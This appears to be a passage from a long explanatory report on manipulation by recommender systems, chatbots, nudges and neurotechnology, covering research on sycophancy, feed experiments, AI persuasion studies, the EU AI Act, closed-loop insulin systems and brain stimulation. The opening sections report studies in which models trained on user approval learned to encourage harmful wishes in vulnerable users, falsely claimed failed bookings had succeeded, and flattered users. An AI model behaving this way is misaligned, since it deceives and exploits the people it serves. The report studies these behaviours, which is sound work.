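| Talking about a problem such as drug use | Support for the harmful wish | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Hearing nothing about an error | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the dangers |
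| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful answers appeared within a few rounds. This is only moderately surprising when every simulated user rewarded them, an assumption Williams and colleagues call unrealistic for the conversations about personal problems. They therefore repeated that part with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background notes implying they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged their harmful wishes while giving everyone else suitable advice, even when the notes did not describe these users as gullible.

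Harm confined to 2% of users is hard to find. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, and they showed none at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to protect vulnerable users, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Another approach used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the model from falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk them out of travelling instead.

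These conversations were only one or two exchanges long, so a short horizon would not have helped. The feed in the earlier example had to give the viewer a new taste before it could benefit, whereas this model exploited wishes and blind spots that its users already had. Williams and colleagues therefore call this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models but did not test any of the models on real users.

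In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 deployed chatbots, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable conduct. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a quarrel. The forum had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

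Cheng and colleagues measured the effects of such answers in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a quarrel from their own life with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot for eight turns. On a seven-point scale, those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In another experiment, telling participants that a reply came from an AI instead of a person did not significantly change either effect. The experiments recorded only immediate judgments and intentions, so they don't show whether fewer people went on to apologise.

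Participants nevertheless trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A developer who trained on such ratings would therefore reward flattery. These findings show an incentive for flattery, and the tests of the 11 models show that deployed chatbots flatter, but neither shows that the incentive is the cause. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of this tendency comes from training on human feedback and how much from the text that models first learn to imitate.

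### Field experiments on social media feeds

The clearest evidence that a deployed recommender changes attitudes comes from X, formerly Twitter. In summer 2023, Gauthier and colleagues, working independently of the company, randomly assigned active US users to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. The algorithmic feed selected and ordered posts, including some from accounts the user did not follow, while the chronological feed showed the newest posts from accounts the user followed. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

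About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Compared with those who stayed on it, the ones who switched to the algorithm used X more and gave more conservative answers about current politics:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
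- They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

The difference was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. The effect is small for an individual, but it came from only seven weeks of use. The algorithm had no significant effect on which party people identified with, life satisfaction, or affective polarisation, which is the gap in how warmly people feel towards the two parties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities.

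Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect. People who moved from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had about the same political attitudes as those who stayed on the algorithmic feed. A small sample is unlikely to explain this result, since the comparison included 3,759 people, while the one for switching the algorithm on included 1,206.

Gauthier and colleagues trace part of the difference to the accounts people followed. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and showed fewer posts from traditional news organisations. By the end of the experiment, 11.7% of users new to the algorithm followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who later switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it, so posts from those accounts still appeared in their chronological feeds. But the people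 who used the chronological feed before the experiment had chosen it over X's default, and they may also have been easier to influence for some other reason.

The result helps to explain an earlier null finding. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Gauthier and colleagues report that this changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes or polarisation. Because that experiment only switched the algorithm off, it could have missed a lasting effect the algorithm had already had.

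Small changes within a feed may also affect how supporters of different parties feel about each other. Gauthier and colleagues describe another independent study on X, in which a browser extension moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility between parties up or down the feed. This changed affective polarisation. Comparing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one may hide such an effect, because the two feeds differ in many ways at once.

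None of these experiments shows that a platform's software acts on an incentive to change its users. X's algorithm may have promoted conservative posts because it predicted more clicks on them, with the change in opinion as a side effect. Elon Musk's politics might also have influenced the feed, although an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, long before he bought the company. To test for user tampering, a platform could train one recommender to maximise the next click and another to maximise engagement over several months, then compare what they show the same people. It would be evidence of tampering if the second recommender kept showing people posts they initially ignored, and they later clicked on more of the same kind.

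## Nudges, persuasion and manipulation

X users can switch from its algorithmic feed to a chronological one with a tap, yet the algorithm still affected their attitudes. Anyone who arranges a feed, a form or a menu influences what people choose from it, even if every option stays open. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call such influence a *nudge*. Their 2008 definition, which Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) quote, covers any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing people's economic incentives. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid.

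By this definition a warning label is a nudge, but a tax or a fine is not, because taxes and fines make an option expensive. Sunstein (2024) also counts a GPS as a nudge. He notes that some nudges inform people, some make a choice easier, and others rely on inertia and procrastination. A GPS gives the driver a suggestion to think about, whereas a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, often works because the person doesn't think about it. The person being nudged takes the last step in both cases, so knowing who takes it does not show whether the influence respects that person's decision.

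### Whether someone has to steer

*Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) defends nudging with the example of a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever food comes early in the line. The director has to put something first. She could choose the order that leaves customers best off, the order that makes them most obese, or a random order. She could also try to give them what they would choose on their own, but if their choices depend on the order, they may have no settled preference for her to follow.

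Presentation affects other choices too. When US employers enrolled workers in a pension plan unless they opted out, instead of waiting for them to opt in, participation rose dramatically. Patients are far more likely to agree to an operation when they hear that 90% of those who have it are alive after five years than when they hear that 10% are dead, and the wording affects doctors in the same way. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that since options have to be presented somehow, planners should choose a presentation that makes people better off and let them opt out.

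This argument shows that people will always be subject to some influence, but not that anyone must influence them on purpose. *Nudge and the manipulation of choice* makes this objection, arguing that policymakers take on responsibilities when they intentionally intervene in people's lives.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object that nudges can reduce people's autonomy even when they leave their freedom intact. In passages quoted in Collins (2018), *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they define autonomy as the control people have over their own evaluations and deliberation. An employer who offers a pension plan gives her staff a new option. If she then sets a default because she knows they tend not to change it, their options stay the same, but their savings partly reflect her tactics instead of their own judgment.

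Hausman and Welch think this can be worse than open coercion. A driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine knows why she is doing it. A government that made people brush their teeth by flashing subliminal messages during television programmes would punish nobody, but it would interfere with how they make up their minds. Gingerich (2015), in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, quotes their conclusion that attempts to undermine a person's control over her deliberation are, on the face of it, a threat to liberty.

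They accept some nudges. They argue that influence nobody can avoid must be permissible, and that a cooling-off period after a purchase counteracts hasty decisions without favouring either choice. They also distinguish nudges that distort decisions further from those that only replace an accidental distortion with a different one. But they say that even the second kind, when deliberate, imposes one person's will on another.

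A planner who wants to help also needs a standard for what counts as a better choice. Hausman (2022) argues in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that Thaler and Sunstein's standard is what people would prefer if their preferences were purified of error, but that behavioural economics suggests people have no stable ranking of their options to purify. This weakens the cafeteria argument, because if customers have no settled preferences about food, the director cannot easily defend her arrangement as the one they really want.

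### Nudges that work best unnoticed

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, suspects that nudges like the cafeteria's typically work better when people are unaware of them. He gives the example of buyers who add an expensive radio to a new car but would never pay the same price for it a day later. Once someone points this out, they try to make the two decisions consistent, some by declining the radio and others by deciding it was worth the money all along. Bovens infers that they had been acting on something they would not accept as a reason.

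Luc Bovens distinguishes two levels of openness. A government has *type interference transparency* if it announces that it uses a technique, and *token interference transparency* if people can recognise each use of it. He imagines a health campaign that splices subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme. The government could announce the policy, but viewers couldn't tell when the pictures were affecting them or whether they had begun to promote the governing party.

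A sign explaining why the salads come first might stop the nudge from working, so Bovens asks only that each nudge be transparent in principle, meaning that a watchful customer could notice the placement, work out the reason for it, and complain. This protects people who never agreed to the policy, but it depends on someone being watchful.

Noticing a nudge is also different from being able to resist it. De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people may be able to resist a nudge that is not transparent. For example, a customer who dislikes salad can walk past it without realising that anyone meant to tempt her. People can also see exactly how they are being influenced and still give in.

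It also matters whether the nudge serves the person's own aims. Bovens is less troubled by a default that helps someone who keeps forgetting to fill in a form, or who wants to save but lacks the willpower, than by one that steers her towards something she has considered and rejected. If she has decided that she needs no larger pension, the default may still make her save more, but it does not make her frugal, and her saving no longer fits the rest of what she wants. A long series of nudges might eventually remove this conflict by giving her a taste for saving, but that would change her preferences, as a feed can, and some people would find this more worrying.

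Bovens also suggests that people who are constantly nudged may become less able to run their own lives. He calls this infantilisation and admits that it is hard to test. Even if researchers found that people in countries with many nudges took less responsibility for themselves, that might be why governments introduced the nudges.

### Building competence instead

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose *boosts*, which aim to improve people's ability to choose instead of steering them to a particular choice. One boost teaches people to convert probabilities into counts. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Many people would conclude that someone who tests positive is probably ill. Counts make the correct answer easier to see. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 8 of them test positive, as do 99 of the 990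 healthy people, so only 8 of the 107 positive results, or about 7%, come from ill people.

Presenting numbers as counts helps people with one problem, but teaching them to convert numbers to counts themselves has a longer-lasting effect. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite a study in which people who had learned the conversion from a computer program performed just as well 15 weeks later. Some boosts are simpler. One experiment taught owners of very small businesses to keep business and household money in separate drawers and to leave an IOU whenever they moved cash between them. This improved their financial practices more than a standard accounting course did.

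Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest distinguishing nudges from boosts by removing the intervention. If people return to their earlier behaviour, it was probably a nudge, and if the new behaviour lasts, it was more likely a boost. Developers could test an AI adviser this way by checking how well its users choose after a month without it. An adviser that makes users better at comparing loans respects their judgment in a way that merely picking good loans for them does not.

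Boosts also require people's cooperation, so anyone who doesn't share the aim can decline to learn. Boosts are therefore easier to defend than nudges, but less useful to people who lack the time or interest. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff regard it as an open question whether a boost would raise savings more than a good default. Competence helps people only with information they can check, and a very capable adviser may give reasons that few people could assess.

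### Two accounts of manipulation

Many critics call nudges manipulative, and whether they are right depends on what manipulation is. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) reports their view that a person is manipulated when she isn't aware of how someone is influencing her decision and could not easily become aware of it. This separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. Someone robbed at gunpoint, for example, knows why she is handing over her purse.

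The account does not require people to understand psychology. A smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet can guess roughly why it is there, even if she knows nothing about how disgust affects decisions.

Klenk objects that some manipulation is obvious. In one of his examples, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, a worker openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that she will lose a promotion to him. Both targets can see what is happening. A defender of Susser and colleagues could answer that the colleague gave in to temptation knowingly, so the decision was still her own even though it was bad for her.

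Klenk's other objection is harder to answer. If manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride stops being a manipulator as soon as she sees through him, although he has done nothing differently. The definition also implies that public education could end manipulation by making everyone alert enough to notice it, which Klenk thinks wrongly puts the burden on the people being targeted.

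Klenk proposes that manipulation is *careless influence*. Someone acts manipulatively if he uses a method to get another person to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method reveals any reasons she may have for it. For example, a salesman manipulates a customer if he appeals to her pride and would have done so whether or not this told her anything about why she should buy the car. Klenk accepts that parents often influence small children in this way, as do the designers of many nudges. He thinks such influence is often permissible, so on his account manipulation is not always wrong.

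Klenk describes the manipulator's attitude, but an indifferent adviser may still happen to inform people. A salesman who cares only about his commission might mention a car's excellent brakes because that helps him sell it, and the customer would then have a good reason to buy it. It is more useful to define manipulation as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of informing it. This definition includes open manipulation, and we can apply it to software without deciding whether software has attitudes.

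### A default, a frightening statistic and a well-chosen truth

A pension default with a clear letter about opting out is not hidden, so it is not manipulative on Susser and colleagues' account. Klenk's account would still count it as manipulative if the employer chose it because it works and did not care whether it showed workers why they should save. If the test is how the default influences people, the answer varies from worker to worker. One may take the default as a recommendation from someone who has studied pensions, which is a reason to keep it. Another may never open the letter and keep the default out of inertia. An employer who wants to respect the second worker's judgment could ask her to confirm the choice after a few months.

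The second case is a true statement about medical risk. Herzog and Hertwig's *Kompetenzen mit Boosts stärken* discusses a risk that rises from 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. A doctor can truthfully describe this as a 100% increase or as one additional case per 7,000 women, about 0.014 percentage points. If he gives only the first figure to frighten a patient out of a treatment, this would be manipulation under both accounts, because he hides information she needs and does not care whether she understands her reasons. If he repeats the figure from a headline without wanting her to do anything in particular, he misinforms her but does not manipulate her. Herzog and Hertwig's boost is to ask for the absolute risks whenever someone quotes a relative one, which helps the patient in both situations.

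Such questions don't expose an adviser that can predict which true statement will sway a particular listener. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 50% chance that surgery is right for her, and there are 20 relevant facts. Ten of them each double the odds that it is, and the other ten each halve them. If she heard all 20, she would still put the chance at 50%. If the adviser mentions only three favourable facts and she assumes they are a fair sample, she will put it at 8 in 9, or 89%, even if she checks each fact and finds it true.

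An adviser has to select which facts to give a patient, since nobody wants all of them. Whether it informs or manipulates her depends on how it selects. A developer could test this by changing what persuades the patient while keeping her medical situation the same. Suppose she responded to stories about grandchildren instead of survival rates. If the adviser switched to those stories even though grandchildren had no bearing on her decision, it would be choosing what to say by what sways her. It would pass the test if it switched from percentages to counts because she found counts clearer, or if it mentioned grandchildren because she had said she wanted to be able to lift them.

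A chatbot trained on its users' approval can learn to select in this way. The result can fit Klenk's description of influence that disregards reasons even if the chatbot intends nothing.

### Presentation that adapts to one person

In *'Hypernudge'*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) described how large amounts of data make it possible to continuously adjust what each person sees in response to what they do. She called this a *hypernudge*. The paper distinguishes software that makes decisions automatically from software that guides human decisions. It focuses on the second, advisory kind, which channels people's attention towards choices the designer prefers.

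An ordinary nudge is like a cafeteria that shows everyone the same salads. A hypernudge is like a cafeteria that rearranges its shelves for each customer, using everything she has previously picked up, put back or looked at for a few seconds. Several of the usual defences of nudging fail for hypernudges.

- **Some presentation is unavoidable.** The cafeteria needs an order, but it doesn't need a different one for each customer, revised after each hesitation. A designer can choose not to collect the data.
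- **A watchful person could unmask it.** Bovens's customer can see the salads and infer the policy. With a hypernudge she sees only her own shelves and cannot tell how they differ from anyone else's, or from what she would have seen a day earlier. This puts her close to the viewer of subliminal images.
- **People can easily refuse.** Each refusal tells the system to try something else. If a customer had a 90% chance of resisting each attempt, and the attempts were independent, she would have only a 12% chance of resisting 20 in a row.

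Adaptive systems also make public complaint harder, because two users may have no experience in common. When everyone gets the same default, one annoyed employee can alert the rest.

Consent is the strongest remaining defence. Bovens sees little wrong with nudging oneself, or with choosing a partner or employer who will do it. A runner might want an app that learns which messages get her out of bed, even if she would rather not know how each one works. But she has consented only to help with running, and would have reason to object if the app used what it had learned to sell her shoes. A company could also restore some transparency by showing users why a message appeared and what the non-personalised version would have been.

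### How strong nudges are

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which would move the average person from the 50th percentile of the un-nudged group to about the 67th. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates such averages. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier et al., 2022) reanalysed the data and reported a corrected estimate of 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. An effect of 0.04 would move the average person only to about the 52nd percentile.

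An average across such different interventions is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them, and the correction did not settle whether defaults work. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of selective publication by obtaining all the trials run by two large US "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. The nudges in these 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

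An effect of 1.4 percentage points is still worth the price of a letter, since it would mean 14,000 more responses from a million people. But it suggests that most people who receive an ordinary nudge behave as they would have anyway. The worry is that AI might be much more persuasive than a letter.

### Persuasion by conversational AI

The largest experiment so far suggests that short conversations with AI can change people's political opinions, though mainly for reasons other than personal tailoring. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions is estimated to move opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Roughly 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

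Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Giving a model information about the participant added less than one point on average. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence, or what looked like them, worked best. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and in the most persuasive setting about 30% of their checkable claims were inaccurate.

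*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, found a larger role for tailoring. In online debates among 900 participants, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64% of the time, excluding ties, when it was given basic facts such as the other person's age and politics. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. Neither study tested an adviser that had talked with someone for months, which would be closer to a hypernudge.

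Hause Lin and colleagues tested how well AI models persuade voters about real candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The models mostly argued politely from evidence, and became much less persuasive when researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

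These results are partly reassuring, because people changed their minds in response to what sounded like reasons. But an argument based on false facts only appears to inform people, and few can check twenty claims during a short conversation. Participants had also agreed to talk about politics with a machine for a study, whereas people outside a study may leave before hearing the arguments. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may understate what current models can do.

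### Rules against manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that distort behaviour in a harmful way by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

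The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so a company cannot escape it by showing that nobody planned the harm. It can therefore cover systems that learn manipulative behaviour from their rewards, although the word "purposefully" leaves room for argument about them. The harm condition excludes many cases, including the pension default and an adviser that uses carefully selected facts to sell people slightly worse phone contracts. The ban could apply to an adviser that talked patients out of cancer treatment, but a regulator would have to show that the patients would otherwise have decided differently. If the system says something different to everyone, showing this would require records of many conversations and a comparison group.

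Developers' commitments are broader and don't require proof of harm. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including human agency. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude includes a test close to Susser and colleagues' definition: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test would flag the adviser that switched to grandchildren, but not an open guilt trip.

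No regulator can fine a company merely for falling short of such a value, and the company can rewrite it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that publishing the rules lets people identify and question unfair treatment. That works for behaviour that users can see, such as a refusal to answer. But a user who hears three true sentences cannot know about the 17 that were left out. Outsiders could therefore check a commitment to human agency only if the company let them run the same conversation with many listeners and compare what each one heard.

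## Direct intervention on bodies and brains

Defaults, feeds and chatbots influence people through what they see or hear, while some medical devices change the body or brain directly. An insulin pump can lower a patient's blood sugar while she sleeps, and a brain stimulator can stop a tremor or change a mood without needing her attention. These devices are the clearest examples of systems that act on a person, and insulin systems work better than leaving every adjustment to the patient.

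### An insulin dose with and without a decision

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose (sugar) out of the blood, so they have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin does damage over years, while too much can quickly cause confusion and, in severe cases, unconsciousness or death.

A dose calculator only advises. Suppose a woman is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. For her, one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, or lowers her glucose by 3 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). Her glucose is 12, her target is 6, and one unit from an earlier dose is still working. The calculator recommends:

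60/10 + (12 − 6)/3 − 1 = 7 units

She makes the final decision, and she may have information that the calculator lacks. If she plans to go for a run, which will probably lower her glucose, she might take 5 units of insulin instead.

A closed-loop system does a similar calculation but also delivers the insulin:

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes.
2. A program on the pump or a phone estimates how much earlier insulin is still working and predicts where glucose is heading.
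3. The program compares the prediction with the target and works out how much insulin would close the gap.
4. The pump delivers that amount, or pauses if the prediction is too low.
5. The next reading shows what happened, and the cycle starts again.

Many of these programs use *model predictive control*. They simulate the next few hours under different series of doses, choose the best series, deliver only its first dose, and recalculate when the next reading arrives. They can therefore correct a bad prediction before delivering much insulin based on it.

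A reading every five minutes adds up to 288 a day. If the woman had to approve each adjustment, the device would wake her repeatedly through the night, so in practice an advisory version would adjust her insulin far less often.

Many insulin delivery systems divide dosing decisions between an algorithm and the user. In *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy* (2017), an algorithm directed the pump day and night, while a standard calculator worked out doses for meals. Users of such hybrid systems make decisions about mealtime insulin but not about overnight delivery. In *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (2023), Daly, Boughton and colleagues tested a system that also controls insulin delivery at meals.

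### What automation adds

Trials usually measure how much of the day a person's glucose stays between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L. *New closed-loop insulin systems* (2021) reviews a six-month trial of 168 people aged 14 or over. Time in this range rose from 61% to 71% in the closed-loop group, a gain of about 2.4 hours a day. It stayed at 59% in the comparison group, which had a pump and a glucose sensor but no closed loop. The closed-loop group also spent less time with low glucose, and every participant completed the study.

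More insulin reduces high readings but normally causes more lows, so it matters that automation improved both. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump Therapy* reports results for 36 adults who used each treatment for 12 days. Typical time in range was 61% with the pump and sensor and 69% with the closed loop. Time below 3.9 mmol/L fell from 3.5% to 1.6%, or from about 50 minutes a day to 23. The automatic system worked only 90.2% of the time, so people still had to do without it for more than two hours a day on average.

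The benefit also appeared in a frailer group. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) describes a trial of 26 adults on dialysis, with an average age of 68. Their blood sugar was in the target range 52.8% of the time with a fully automatic system and 37.7% with their usual treatment. They used about as much insulin in both periods, which suggests that the system timed it better. But they could not see their sensor readings during the usual treatment, so some of the gain may have come from better information instead of automation. The one severe episode of low blood sugar in the automatic period happened while the algorithm was off. A single event proves little, but it shows that handing control back to a person is not always the safe option.

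These trials were small, and two lasted only weeks, but patients had better glucose control and fewer dangerous lows. That is a good reason to let routine adjustments happen without a human decision.

### Consent given in advance

A patient who switches on a closed-loop insulin system agrees to a procedure rather than to each dose. This is reasonable because she knows what the procedure is for and can check whether it is working by measuring her blood glucose with a separate meter. Users of a feed that maximises time on a site have no such check, because they didn't ask it to increase that time.

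She can also stop the device, but she can't take back insulin that it has already delivered. She can only eat sugar and wait. Because low glucose causes confusion, a serious overdose also weakens the judgment she would need to notice the problem and override the device. Designers therefore have to build in caution beforehand, which is why the system in the 12-day trial used a less aggressive version of its makers' earlier algorithm.

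Deep brain stimulation makes prior consent harder to rely on. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain, and a device sends pulses through them, most often to control the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. In adaptive versions, the electrodes also record brain activity, and software adjusts the current as signals linked to the symptoms change. This feedback loop has the same structure as an insulin system. For tremor, it meets much the same conditions, since the patient can see whether her hand is shaking and can have the current turned down.

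But stimulation can change more than its target. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became euphoric and disinhibited after receiving an ordinary, non-adaptive stimulator. He bought several houses with mortgages, bought several cars, and got into a crash. The stimulation was reversible, but while it was on, he denied that anything about him had changed and saw no reason to turn it off. When it was off, he admitted that his judgment had been impaired, but his physical symptoms came back.

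A self-adjusting device for mood could make this worse. If it increased the current whenever it detected distress, it would also suppress any distress about its own effects that might otherwise lead the patient to complain. Her prior consent should therefore name someone else, such as her husband or doctor, who may turn the device down. The consent should also provide for periods of weaker stimulation in which she can review what has changed.

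### Whether the route into the mind matters

The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis* (2007), argues that an intervention is not especially problematic just because it is internal, although most people would find it more troubling if someone changed their opinions with an electrode than with a conversation. He relies on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's idea that the mind can extend beyond the skull. In their example, Otto has a poor memory and uses a notebook to look up where he needs to go, while Inga simply remembers. If the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, it is arguably part of his mind, and anyone who edits it is altering his mind from outside.

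*Against Strong Ethical Parity* (Heinrichs, 2017) sets out two versions of Levy's *parity principle*. The strong version holds that because the mind extends into its surroundings, changing the external things a person uses to think is, all else being equal, ethically equivalent to changing her brain. The weak version treats the two kinds of change alike only to the extent that our reasons for objecting to one also apply to the other, whether or not the mind extends beyond the brain.

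Heinrichs points out that the strong version needs an unstated premise, that everything contributing to a mind deserves the same protection. This is hard to believe because, as the legal scholar John Danaher notes in *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*, a person can replace a lost notebook or phone, but someone who loses the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form lasting memories, may never form another lasting memory. The weak version can accept this difference, since permanent loss is a reason that applies to the hippocampus and not to the notebook. It asks only that people be consistent, so it holds an argument and a device to the same standards. Levy said in an Oxford seminar that what matters is how the intervention affects the person.

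The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel think that the way an intervention reaches the mind does matter. In a passage quoted in Ligthart's *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (2025), they call an intervention *indirect* if it works through the senses and psychological processes, as speech does. A *direct* intervention, such as a drug or electrical stimulation, reaches the brain some other way. People can usually question what they hear before it changes them, but they have little or no control over what an electrical current does to them. Bublitz and Merkel therefore argue that people have less control over the mental states that direct interventions produce, and that these states reflect less of who they are. They propose a legal right to mental self-determination and a new criminal offence to protect it.

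The ethicists Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer distinguish active from passive change. Therapy works only if the patient puts in effort, which gives her many chances to reject a change or to stop. Deep brain stimulation works without effort from her, so a change can be abrupt, or she can fail to notice it, as the Dutch patient did. Focquaert and Schermer accept passive interventions if the person consents and has counselling before and after to help her make sense of the results.

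### One belief, two causes

Suppose Ana comes to believe that her brother did not take money from their mother's account. In one case, she reads bank records showing that their mother withdrew it herself. In the other, someone stimulates Ana's brain without asking her, and she ends up holding the same belief with the same confidence.

Bublitz and Merkel can object to the stimulation because Ana had no chance to question it. Focquaert and Schermer would object that she was passive and had not consented. Levy can object to its effects on Ana, whether or not electrodes were used. Stimulation gives her the same belief as reading the records would, but the effects differ once the evidence changes. If the bank discovers that it sent the wrong records, Ana will reconsider her belief if she formed it by reading them, but if stimulation produced it, the correction gives her no reason to revise it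 because she never relied on the records.

Douglas (2026) builds a theory around this difference in *Protecting Minds*, arguing that people have a right against some interventions that change their mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons for the change. Brain stimulation without consent is the most obvious violation, but he also includes subliminal images and loot boxes, the randomised rewards in some computer games.

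| How Ana gets the belief | Direct? | Passive? | Would the belief respond to new evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reads the records | No | No | Yes |
| Subliminal images | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Stimulation that implants the belief | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Stimulation that helps her concentrate while she reads the records | Yes | In part | Yes |

The last case is a problem for anyone who objects to directness itself, because the current helps Ana follow the evidence. Applying it without asking her would still be wrong, but her belief would be no less her own. The subliminal images are indirect, yet they leave her little control. Bublitz and Merkel can object to these images too, since they also condemn influence that exploits mental weaknesses. Their underlying concern is therefore control, and whether an influence is direct or indirect is evidence of how much control a person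 has.

Levy doubts that directness is even a useful rule of thumb, because indirect interventions currently threaten people's autonomy far more often than direct ones. But this may only be because indirect interventions are so common. If covert brain stimulation undermined people's control half the time and advertisements did so once in a thousand times, advertisements could still do more damage overall because there are so many of them. Directness would still be a good reason to examine an intervention closely.

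Ligthart reaches a similar position in law. Some scholars would limit the human right to mental integrity to direct interventions that cause harm. He objects that the European Court of Human Rights already applies the right to indirect influences, such as threats of violence and defamation. Requiring harm could also leave people unprotected against someone who secretly used weak electrical currents to make them happier. Ligthart would apply the right to any significant interference without consent, and consider how direct the interference was when deciding whether it was justified.

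### A moral adviser and a moral pill

The same disagreement arises over *moral enhancement*, meaning attempts to make people morally better. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose software that helps people live up to their own values. Someone who cares about animal welfare may still buy the wrong eggs because she has no time to investigate farms. She would tell the software what matters to her, or answer questions from which it could work out her principles. It would gather the facts and rank her options by how well each fits her principles. Its advice would always be conditional on those principles, and she could ignore it or decide that she got her principles wrong.

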